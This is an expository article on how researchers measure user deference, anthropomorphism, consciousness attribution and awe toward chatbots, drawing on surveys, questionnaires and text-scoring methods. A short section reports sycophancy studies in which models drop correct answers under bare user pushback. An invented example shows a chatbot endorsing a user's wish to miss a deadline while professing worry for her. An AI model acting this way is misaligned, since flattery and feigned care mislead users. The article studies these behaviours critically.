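# Measuring user deference and anthropomorphism toward conversational AI systems

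## What deference, awe, mind attribution and dependence are

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that hold a dialogue in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Some users treat a chatbot as an authority, revere it, credit it with a mind, rely on its advice or become attached to it. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers often study these responses under the heading of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human characteristics to something non-human. Researchers use the term loosely. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) found that 12 of the 22 studies they examined on anthropomorphism in chatbots gave no explicit theoretical basis for the term.

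### Five responses to a chatbot

An invented exchange shows how much a loose heading can lump together. A tenant wants her deposit back, and the claim form on her desk gives this Friday as the deadline. She asks a chatbot, "Is it all right if I send the claim form next month?" The chatbot says next month is fine and adds that it is worried because she sounds tired. She replies, "Thank you for caring about me. I'll wait, then."

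A user defers when they replace their own judgment with the chatbot's. The tenant probably defers, because she asks for permission and drops the question once she has an answer. Whether that was foolish is a separate question that depends on how reliable the chatbot is on tenancy rules and what else she knew. Some users go further and use wording that places the chatbot above them as an expert, a master or a divine figure. This is called authority projection, and the tenant's request is at most a faint case of it.

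The tenant's thanks suggest mind attribution, the part of anthropomorphism that ascribes mental states such as knowing, wanting, feeling or being conscious, though she may just be being polite. The chatbot's line about being worried is humanlike model behaviour, meaning that the software presents itself as a person would. It is also relationship-seeking behaviour because it invites a personal bond. Both terms describe the chatbot's output, and the tenant could read the line without believing it.

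Over-reliance is acting on a chatbot's output when the output is wrong or when the user's own judgment was better. The tenant over-relies because of the Friday deadline, which a researcher could not learn from the conversation alone.

Awe is a response to something that feels vast and hard to comprehend. The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt described it in roughly these terms in 2003, as a combination of perceived vastness and a need to revise one's picture of the world. Reverence is the expression of awe in words or conduct. The tenant shows neither; she treats the chatbot much as she would a clerk at a counter. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for emotional support or daily functioning, and feeling distress when it is unavailable. One evening's messages aren't enough to tell whether the tenant is dependent in this way, because they don't show how she copes when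 the service is down.

Any of these can occur alone. An engineer may adopt a chatbot's unit conversions without considering whether it has a mind. A philosopher may believe that chatbots are conscious and never take their advice. Someone else may marvel at the range of topics a chatbot can discuss without asking it for anything. A widower who chats to one every night may know it is software and ignore its suggestions, yet still be distraught during an outage. The least obvious case is over-reliance without deference, in which a user weighs the chatbot's answer against their own, gives it somewhat too much weight, and switches from a right answer to a wrong one while still making the decision themselves.

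Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that mind attribution and deference are separate, calling anthropomorphism "a vehicle, not a driver of deference". They point out that everyone agrees humans have minds, yet there are many humans one would not ask to calculate a dosage. On their account, seeing a mind in a chatbot makes it look like something that could take over a judgment, and people let it do so because they believe it knows more than they do. The argument is conceptual and does not rest on an experiment. It is consistent with *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026), a user study of people who attribute authority to AI, which found that trust in automation was a primary factor.

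### Origins of the ideas

Worry about these responses goes back to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes a simple method. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, matched the sentence against a template and rearranged the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it kept the words after "you", changed "me" to "you" and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it used a content-free remark or reused earlier material.

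Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose that setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing of the world without looking ignorant. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the request has a purpose. People credited the program with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", but Weizenbaum wrote that the speaker supplied all of these. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines in conversation, and did not set out to build a chatbot.

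By 1976 Weizenbaum was describing users' reactions as "powerful delusional thinking", a phrase the philosopher Uwe Peters quotes in a study of how people talk about chatbot consciousness. The phrase has long been in use, but it rests on observation. Weizenbaum did not count how many users reacted this way or establish what they believed when they did.

Later experiments suggested a less dramatic interpretation. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed studies in which people applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes, politeness and reciprocity. In one study, people rated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it, as they might to spare a human teacher's feelings (recounted in Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007). Nass and colleagues called this line of research "Computers Are Social Actors". Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism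 cannot explain the results. They attributed them to mindlessness, in which a social cue triggers a well-practised habit and the person need not believe anything about the machine.

The habit has limits. Schechtman found crucial differences between how people converse with a program and how they converse with what they take to be a person. Aharoni and Fridlund likewise saw more interpersonal displays from people who thought their interviewer was human. So people keep track of what they are talking to, even while they are polite to it. The tenant's "thank you" is therefore weak evidence of mind attribution on its own.

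The usual explanation for why people go beyond manners and ascribe a mind is the three-factor theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It is the theory that the studies reviewed by Ferrario and colleagues most often rely on. First, people know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. Second, they want to understand and predict the thing, and "it wants to help me" is a workable prediction. Third, they want contact, which a lonely person may seek from anything that responds. The theory predicts more anthropomorphism among people who know little about how chatbots work, who find them unpredictable or who lack company.

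Attributing a mind to something can mean attributing agency, experience or both. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than two thousand people online to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on eighteen mental capacities. Their 2007 analysis reduced the answers to these two dimensions. Agency covers capacities such as planning, memory, thought and self-control, while experience covers hunger, fear, pain, joy and consciousness. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, and the robot some agency and almost no experience. A user who trusts a chatbot's reasoning ascribes agency to it, while one who sincerely thanks it for caring ascribes experience. A researcher who asks only whether a chatbot "has a mind" can't tell which of the two a user is ascribing.

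### When deference is reasonable

People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and would be worse off if they refused. Philosophers explain this with the idea of an epistemic authority, which is someone in a substantially better position than you to reach the truth in some domain, whom you correctly recognise as such, and who is able and prepared to help. This simplifies the definition that *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. Whether something is an authority depends on the subject and on who is deferring, so a chatbot could be an authority on French grammar for a beginner but not for a translator.

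Whether software can be an epistemic authority is disputed. Rico Hauswald argued in a 2025 article that AI can be one in a functional sense. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), his reason is that the gaps in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those found with human authorities. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticised the article, and Hauswald replied in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, but they allow them a weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that a language model is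 not the kind of thing that could deserve trust or fail to deserve it, because it separates likely continuations from unlikely ones and has no internal means of testing a claim.

Whether a chatbot can be an authority depends on whether authority requires beliefs and understanding or only a good record. For measurement, the record matters more. A researcher can check how often a chatbot is right about tenancy deadlines without settling whether it believes anything, and a user has a reason to follow a source with an excellent record whether or not it counts as an authority.

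How far to follow it is a further question. On the view that Lange calls AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The case for it is arithmetical. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right and the user alone would get 70. Adopting every answer scores 90. If the user overrules the chatbot on 20 questions, with no sense of where it errs, the expected score falls to 86. But a user who can spot and correct four of the chatbot's ten mistakes reaches 94, and to do that they must keep their own reasons in play. Lange favours this second approach, in which the output counts as one weighty reason among others. On this account a user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

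- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The tenant fails on the last of these because the form was on her desk. A count of followed errors also cannot by itself show that users trust too much, because even reasonable deference leads to some over-reliance. For a user who cannot spot errors, adopting all 100 answers is the better of the two available policies, but it still means acting on ten wrong ones, and each of those ten is over-reliance by definition.

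### Deference and sycophancy

Lange lists freedom from social pressure among the attractions of artificial authorities. This is hard to reconcile with research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. Sycophancy runs in the opposite direction to deference, from the chatbot towards the user. Alnasser and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly names London as the capital of the UK, then apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh when the user flatly denies this.

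They then tested 14 models on 2,310 scripted scenarios in which a simulated user challenges an answer. The models validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim, so a soothing tone is a poor guide to whether the model has given way. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Abandoning a claim isn't always sycophantic, since the user may be right, but many of the scripted challenges were bare assertions such as "That's completely false".

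Deference and sycophancy can reinforce each other. The tenant's question already suggested that she wanted to wait. If the model simply agreed with her, she would be mistaking her own wish for an independent opinion. Her conversation would look like deference to an authority, and in one sense it would be, even though the judgment she deferred to was largely her own.

### What people say, write and do

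Researchers have three kinds of evidence about all this. They can ask people, read what people write to chatbots, or watch what people do.

Asking people is the only direct way to learn what they think, and questionnaires can put the same items to thousands of them. But what people say doesn't always match what they believe. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the words "ChatGPT is conscious". Respondents may give the answer that seems expected, signal loyalty to a community of fellow users, or play along with a fiction. They may also treat the chatbot as conscious out of caution, without judging that it is. Others believe it and would change their minds if shown evidence, and a few hold a fixed delusion. A yes-or-no item records all of these attitudes as "yes". Someone can also sincerely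 deny that a chatbot has feelings and still feel guilty after insulting it.

Conversation logs record what people write to a chatbot without a researcher prompting them. They can reveal patterns that users would not think to report or would be embarrassed to report. They also preserve the exact wording, which matters for authority projection and reverence. But logs mix sincere belief with habitual politeness, jokes and role-play, and they usually end before the user acts. The tenant's log would include a request for permission and a thank-you, but not the form.

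Behaviour is the best evidence of over-reliance, because an experimenter who knows the right answer can see whether a person abandons it and how far they shift towards the advice. It is weaker evidence of motive. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI-written search summaries click through to check the source, and they read this as a sign that people treat the text as an authority. They may be right, but not clicking is equally consistent with indifference or haste. Someone who wanted to know an actor's age, for example, has little reason to check and may not think highly of the summary.

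### Labelling and counting

Conversation logs contain far more text than people can read, so researchers often use a language model, called a model judge, to label them. The judge receives a conversation and written rules, such as a description of what counts as an apology, and returns a label. The researchers then have people label a sample by the same rules and compare the results. Alnasser and colleagues used a judge on all 32,340 of their replies and had an expert label 320 of them. The judge and the expert agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% of the time on what had happened to the original claim. Two human experts who labelled 100 replies agreed on that second question 69% of the time. It was difficult largely because readers had to distinguish a softened claim from an unchanged one.

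Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users labelled as showing a pattern, and the figure depends on which unit is counted. For example, 100 users who each hold ten conversations of ten messages produce 10,000 messages. If 50 of those messages contain a plea for the chatbot's permission, the pattern appears in 0.5% of messages. If the 50 fall in 50 different conversations spread over 20 people, it appears in 5% of conversations and among 20% of users. If one person wrote all 50, across all ten of their conversations, it appears in 1% of conversations and among 1% of users, but still in 0.5% of messages.

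## Asking users directly about human-likeness, consciousness and awe

It is usually clear that a survey's percentages count respondents, but harder to know what the respondents took the question to mean. To find out whether the tenant from the invented exchange sees a mind in her chatbot, a researcher could ask her to rate how humanlike it seemed, describe how readily she sees minds in things generally, judge it against a list of mental capacities, or say outright whether it is conscious. Psychologists have a questionnaire for each of these, and she could score high on one and low on another.

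### Choosing a questionnaire

Researchers who want people's impressions of a particular machine often use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009 for work on robots. Respondents rate the machine on five-point scales between pairs of opposite words. The anthropomorphism section has five pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike and moving rigidly/moving elegantly. The anthropomorphism score is the average of these five ratings. Separate sections cover animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety.

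A chatbot has no body, so researchers have to drop or replace the last pair, which rates movement, and two "Godspeed scores" may then be based on different items. A bigger problem for studying mind attribution is that only one pair concerns a mental state. A user who rates a chatbot 5 for natural, humanlike and lifelike but 1 for conscious still gives it a high anthropomorphism score, an average of 4 out of 5 when the movement pair is dropped.

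The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize rather than their view of a particular machine. Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, who had earlier proposed the three-factor theory, published it in 2010. Its fifteen scored items cover five capacities (consciousness, free will, intentions, emotions and a mind of its own) in technology, animals and nature. One item is "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?", and others concern the free will of a fish and the intentions of the wind. Respondents answer each item from 0 to 10, so the total runs from 0 to 150. Fifteen further items about non-mental traits, such as durability, help identify people who give high ratings to everything.

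The IDAQ suits a study of which people anthropomorphise chatbots, but it cannot show how many do because it has no chatbot item. The total score can also mislead, since a respondent who credits all five animals with rich mental lives can score 50 points without anthropomorphising any machine. A researcher can use the five technology items alone or write a new item in the same form. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) contains such an item, "To what extent do conversational chatbots have minds of their own?", but language models answered it, not people.

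Each mind-perception item covers a single capacity. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 American adults rate how capable ChatGPT was of twenty things, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten concerned intelligence, such as planning, memory and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure. A principal component analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, recovered the same two groups. They correspond closely to the agency and experience dimensions that Gray, Gray and Wegner had found. Intelligence averaged 59 and experience 12, so a single average of all twenty ratings, about 36, would hide how much more intelligence than experience participants attributed to ChatGPT.

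The simplest option is to ask a single question. The same participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Researchers can easily repeat one question in other countries and years, but they have no other answers to check it against if respondents understand "conscious" in different ways.

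### What a human-likeness score contains

An experiment with adolescents shows how much an averaged score can obscure. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 15. The children read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a chatbot answers a student whose classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot writes that it cares, that it is proud of the student and that it is always there to listen. The "transparent" one mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about what many students find difficult. Both encourage the student to speak to the group, and the transcripts are 175 and 179 words long.

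After each transcript, the children rated the chatbot on five pairs of opposites adapted from the Godspeed questionnaire: fake/realistic, machine-like/human-like, artificial/life-like, not aware/aware, and communicates poorly/communicates clearly. The relational chatbot averaged 4.03 out of 5 and the transparent one 3.30.

The last pair is a problem because a good instruction manual also communicates clearly. If a child finds the two chatbots equally machine-like but rates one 5 for clarity and the other 3, the clearer one scores 0.4 higher on "anthropomorphism", more than half of the 0.73-point gap in the study. "Aware" is also ambiguous. A child might mean that the chatbot had registered what the student wrote, or that it has an inner life.

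The five ratings were consistent with each other, with Cronbach's alpha (which approaches 1 as items become more consistent) above 0.91 for both chatbots. But this doesn't show what the items have in common. Children may have rated one chatbot higher on every item simply because they liked it better, and their liking scores did rise, from 3.77 to 4.38. The transparent chatbot had also just told them that AI has no feelings, so they may have rated it lower partly because they had read attentively. The result is good evidence that a chatbot's style changes children's impression of it, but much weaker evidence that the relational style led them to attribute a mind to it.

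The rest of the study is easier to interpret. Emotional closeness, measured with a single item, averaged 2.83 for the transparent chatbot and 3.62 for the relational one, while trust averaged 3.64 and 3.95. Perceived helpfulness did not differ significantly. Asked which chatbot they would prefer to use, 67% of the children chose the relational one and 14% the transparent one. Among parents choosing for their child, 53% chose the relational one and 29% the transparent one. These shares leave out people who wanted neither or were unsure. Compared with children who preferred the transparent chatbot, those who preferred the relational one reported more anxiety, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. These differences were about half a standard deviation or slightly more, but they are correlations, and the children were judging transcripts of someone else's conversation.

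Adults' ratings also depend on presentation. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot display a few lines of "thinking" before its advice. They varied these lines but kept the instructions that generated the advice the same. Participants rated the chatbot as warmer and more empathic when the lines concerned emotional support, and as more competent when they concerned expertise.

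### Surveys of belief in consciousness

Later work most often starts from a survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, using data from mid-2023. According to the University of Waterloo, they surveyed a stratified sample of 300 people in the US, and two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* presented this as most people believing that such models have "conscious experiences just like humans".

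The 2024 survey does not show that two-thirds of respondents thought ChatGPT was conscious, because that share includes everyone who chose 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 100. Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale in a follow-up in July and August 2024, and 57% of the 410 respondents chose 2 or higher. The mean rating was 21.5, but the median was only 6. Even Peters, who is careful about what such answers express, writes that the majority in the 2024 survey "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious", although a rating of 2 or higher shows only that a respondent did not choose the lowest possible mark.

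*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* has since repeated the question with an online panel of 1,736 people in Poland. Of these, 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical.

Asking people for a probability gives a result similar to the median rating. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 838 members of the American public and 582 AI researchers for the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. Many people who give ChatGPT a 5 or a 10 out of 100 on the consciousness scale may mean that there is a small probability it is conscious, rather than that it has a small amount of consciousness, but the scale cannot distinguish the two.

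The longest series comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit, has run in five waves since 2021. Respondents say whether they think any existing robots or AIs are sentient, answering yes, no or not sure. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 18% answered yes in 2021 and about 17% in November 2026.

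In 2024 the institute gave its questionnaire simultaneously to a nationally representative sample and to a sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the items.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
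| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 in the US, mid-2023 | ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, 1–100 | 67% above the lowest point |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 in the US, July–August 2024 | Same | 57% above the lowest point |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 in Poland | Same type of scale | 74% at least minimal consciousness |
| Pauketat and colleagues, national sample | 1,099 in the US, late 2024 | Do sentient robots/AIs exist? | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
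| Pauketat and colleagues, Prolific sample | 1,510 in the US, late 2024 | Same | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| Sentience Institute | 1,344 in the US, November 2026 | Same | About 17% yes |

### Why the percentages differ

Most of the gap between 11% and 74% comes from the response options. Someone who is 98% sure that ChatGPT feels nothing can express the remaining doubt on a hundred-point scale, and is then counted among those who attribute "some" consciousness to it. The same person would probably say no if the options were yes, no and not sure. The 2024 surveys allow a rough comparison, since Colombatto and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. Among Prolific participants, 64% said no to the three-way question, but only 43% chose the lowest point on the scale. The questions also differed in other ways, so the scale may not account for the whole gap.

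Answers also depend on which AI the question asks about. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS data, about 20% of respondents thought some existing AI was sentient, but only about 10% thought ChatGPT was. Because a respondent can believe that some AI is sentient without believing this of the chatbot they use, a researcher who wants to know about users' own chatbots should name them.

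Peters distinguishes consciousness, meaning any subjective experience, from sentience, meaning experience that feels good or bad, and notes that people often conflate them. Ordinary use of the word "sentient" is even looser. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, describes artificial general intelligence as "sentient machines", although a system could be generally capable without feeling anything. Some people who answer yes to the AIMS question may likewise mean that AI has become very clever.

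People may also disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a model's emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more than its displays of knowledge to make its dialogue seem conscious. The same cue raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'. Respondents asked about "ChatGPT" in general can each picture a different conversation.

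Weighting a Prolific sample by age or education won't make it nationally representative. Pauketat and colleagues found that their Prolific respondents were more liberal and less religious than a national sample, and that 64% had conversed with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. The Prolific respondents also scored lower on mind perception. Their greater exposure to AI doesn't explain this, because exposure alone would have predicted higher scores. Factors that the researchers had not measured accounted for the gap.

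### Has belief in AI consciousness grown?

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes "a growing public readiness to attribute conscious character to current technology". Much of the evidence it cites consists of single surveys, including Colombatto and Fleming's from 2024. A single survey cannot show growth, and neither can a comparison between surveys that use different scales.

AIMS is better suited to the question because, as Gault reports, its questionnaire has not changed in five years. Each wave uses a new sample of 1,099 to 1,344 adults. The fall from 18% to 17% is within sampling error. The data are consistent with anything from a true drop of about four points to a rise of about two, but not with a surge. According to the Sentience Institute, ratings of AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT, but had returned to their 2021 level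 by 2026. Respondents also felt less socially connected to AI.

The surveys by Colombatto and colleagues fit this pattern. The share of participants who gave ChatGPT the lowest consciousness rating rose from 33% in mid-2023 to 43% thirteen months later. An advice task added to the second survey is unlikely to explain the fall in ratings, because half of the participants gave their ratings before they saw the task, and their average was, if anything, lower (18.7 against 24.2).

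The flat trend is surprising because "existing AI" meant voice assistants and crude chatbots in 2021, but by 2026 it included systems that hold long, fluent conversations. Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. If use caused that belief, five years of rapid adoption should have raised the national figure. People who already see a mind in a chatbot may use it more, or use may persuade some people while unfavourable news dissuades others. AIMS can't distinguish between these explanations because it surveys different people each time. A sharp rise among the heaviest users could also go undetected in a sample of 1,300.

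Researchers who keep their questions fixed between survey rounds can't correct flaws they find in them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot personas, twice over about a year. In the first round, people picked one main reason for using chatbots, such as companionship or productivity. Many had several reasons, so in the second round the researchers asked them to rate each one separately. This question was better, but the answers weren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The researchers could still track change through a free-text question they asked both times.

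### What a "yes" expresses

The attitudes Peters distinguishes behind "ChatGPT is conscious" differ in practical commitment, which is readiness to assert the sentence, and epistemic commitment, which is treating it as true in one's own reasoning. He compares people who agree that ChatGPT is conscious out of loyalty to fellow users with American conservatives who agreed in polls that Barack Obama was the "antichrist". Those conservatives were probably showing political loyalty, since they did not act as if they believed it.

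It seems doubtful that Americans see yes as the expected answer, though Peters suggests that media describing chatbots in psychological terms may make it look that way. Gault reports that almost 70% of the 2026 AIMS respondents agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings", so most of them would say no if they were trying to fit in.

People may also say that a chatbot is conscious because they hope it is. Peters calls a belief biased when someone maintains it against the evidence because it brings comfort or company. By contrast, a first-time user who knows nothing about how a fluent chatbot works and draws the obvious conclusion that it is conscious has a reasonable belief, though it may be false. Peters also allows for in-between belief, in which a person sincerely says that chatbots are conscious but their quicker, less deliberate reactions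 suggest otherwise.

Positive answers can also come from uncertainty or carelessness, neither of which is among the ten attitudes. A low number on the scale or a "not sure" may express uncertainty. In the national AIMS sample of 2024, 38% were not sure and 17% said yes, so the result depends heavily on whether a report counts only those who said yes or everyone who didn't say no. Peters mentions carelessness but sets it aside. It matters most on the hundred-point scale, where 99 of the 100 possible answers count as attributing some consciousness, so a person clicking at random would almost always be counted with the majority. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 participants for failing too many attention checks in the advice task, but a survey without such checks would have kept similar participants.

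Follow-up questions could separate some of these cases. A researcher could ask how sure respondents are, what would change their minds, and whether they would feel any obligation towards the chatbot, such as an obligation not to delete it. Someone who was playing along has little reason to accept the obligation, while someone acting out of caution may accept it and still decline to call the chatbot conscious. The researcher would have to offer contrary evidence and ask again to distinguish the newcomer's belief from the hopeful user's. Follow-up questions still can't reveal attitudes that people can't report. Peters notes that studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on self-report, so they have captured only the views that respondents were able and willing to state.

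### Measuring awe

A person can be awed by a chatbot without thinking it conscious, so awe needs its own questions. Keltner and Haidt say awe has two components, vastness and a "need for accommodation". Vastness can be physical, as in a cathedral, but a theory that explains a great deal or a person of enormous ability can also be vast. The need for accommodation, a term they took from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, is the need to revise one's picture of the world, and a person can feel it without managing the revision. A user who admires a quick and accurate translation is impressed rather than awed, because the translation is a very good example of something familiar.

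The Awe Experience Scale, which David Yaden and colleagues published in 2019, turns this account into thirty statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Five statements cover each of six aspects:

- vastness ("I felt that I was in the presence of something grand");
- need for accommodation ("I found it hard to comprehend the experience in full");
- a changed sense of time ("I noticed time slowing");
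- a diminished self ("I felt my sense of self shrink");
- connectedness ("I experienced a sense of oneness with all things");
- physical sensations ("I had goosebumps").

Yaden and colleagues developed the scale by having people write about an intense experience of awe and then rate the statements with that experience in mind. The overall average could easily mislead in a different setting, such as conversations with software. A programmer who watches a chatbot solve a problem she had thought impossible might rate vastness and accommodation at 6 and the other four aspects at 2. Her average would be 3.3, below the midpoint of the scale, although she rated both defining components of awe high. A lonely user absorbed in a late-night chat might rate time and connectedness at 6 and everything else at 2, and get the same average with no sign of awe as Keltner and Haidt define it.

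The accommodation items carry a further risk, because a rambling or contradictory answer is also hard to comprehend. A researcher who uses the scale with chatbots should therefore report the six aspects separately, look for people who score high on both vastness and accommodation, and show that the scores distinguish awe from surprise, confusion and ordinary admiration. The scale also concerns a particular episode. Someone who was astonished by their first conversation with a chatbot may no longer be astonished by the hundredth, and a question about how chatbots make them feel "in general" would not separate the two experiences.

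## Detecting mind attribution in the words people use

The words people choose can also show what they take a chatbot to be. Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) quotes people explaining whether they consider AI a friend. One wrote, "I trust AI because he's completely aware of who I am." The question hadn't mentioned awareness, and the respondent chose the pronoun "he" unprompted. Another wrote that AI "understands me" and "does not judge me".

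Researchers have tried to count wording like this automatically. The simplest programs look for particular words wherever they occur. More elaborate ones use the surrounding sentence or information about who is speaking to whom.

### Counting mental-state words

The best-known word list for detecting mind attribution is the Mind Perception Dictionary, from *Language as a window into mind perception* (Schweitzer and Waytz, 2021). A program counts the words in a text that relate to mind, agency or experience. This method is fast, costs little to run and gives the same result every time, and anyone can read the list.

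A count of mental-state words doesn't show whose mind the words describe. "I feel awful and I want to know if I should worry" contains several, all about the user. The count also misses requests for the chatbot's judgment that contain no such words, as when a user describes a savings plan and adds "That's not too much, is it?"

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rate of mental-state words in user messages could pick out those already labelled as treating the assistant as having a mind. Language models played both the user and the assistant. The word rate scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So if you take one message that attributes a mind to the assistant and another of similar length that doesn't, the first has the higher rate only about 55% of the time. The score was low mainly because the simulated users mostly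 attributed a mind by asking for the assistant's view, often without using a listed mental-state word.

A word count can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that people see more of a mind in a chatbot when they bring it their problems. Simulated users wrote about 0.3 more mental-state words per hundred in conversations about personal guidance than in ordinary ones, but they treated the assistant as having a mind about as often in both. The share of assistant messages that described the user's mental states was 17 percentage points higher in the personal guidance conversations.

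Word lists probably do better on texts about the chatbot itself, such as product reviews, because fewer of the mental-state words in them refer to someone else. In a conversation, most of the feelings discussed are the user's.

### Scoring how a sentence frames AI

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) relies on pronouns. English speakers mostly use "he" or "she" for people and "it" for things, so the pronoun that best fits a sentence is a clue to whether the sentence frames its subject as a person or a thing.

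The method starts by finding a sentence that mentions the AI and replacing the mention with a blank. A masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, then gives a probability for each word that could go there. The score compares the human pronouns with the non-human one:

AnthroScore = ln [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

Suppose the sentence is "The chatbot remembered my birthday", and the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.30 and "it" a probability of 0.10. The ratio is 3, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words, such as names, and doesn't affect the result. A score of zero means that the human and non-human pronouns fit equally well. For "The chatbot runs on a server", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which gives a score of about −3.0. (The original version also includes forms such as "him", "her" and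 "its".)

To score a longer text, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues average the scores of its sentences. A post made up of the two sentences above would score about −0.95, so it would look non-human overall despite the birthday. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) instead counts a text as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero. By this rule, the share of research abstracts with anthropomorphic wording rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it reached 48%. This rule is also biased, because longer abstracts have more chances to contain such a sentence. Researchers wrote these abstracts, so the rise is not evidence about ordinary users.

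Two members of the *AnthroScore* team checked the method by labelling 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But in the randomly chosen part of the sample, the average score was −3.28, meaning "it" and its variants were about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. The check therefore supports using AnthroScore to rank sentences, but it gives much weaker support for treating zero as the boundary between human and non-human framing, as later work has done.

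The two labellers also disagreed with AnthroScore on sentences about a model "learning" patterns from data, which they considered ordinary technical language but AnthroScore tends to rate as anthropomorphic. The method currently works only for English, because other languages mark living things differently or not at all.

### Metaphors for AI, 2023 to 2024

The largest application of AnthroScore to the public's own words is Cheng, Lee and colleagues' survey in *From tools to thieves* (2025). They recruited about a thousand Americans through Prolific in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Respondents completed the phrase "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question, which left 11,790 valid metaphors.

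They then sorted the answers into twenty groups, first by computer and then by hand. The most common answers compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Fewer compared it to a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (about 1%) or a thief (0.5%).

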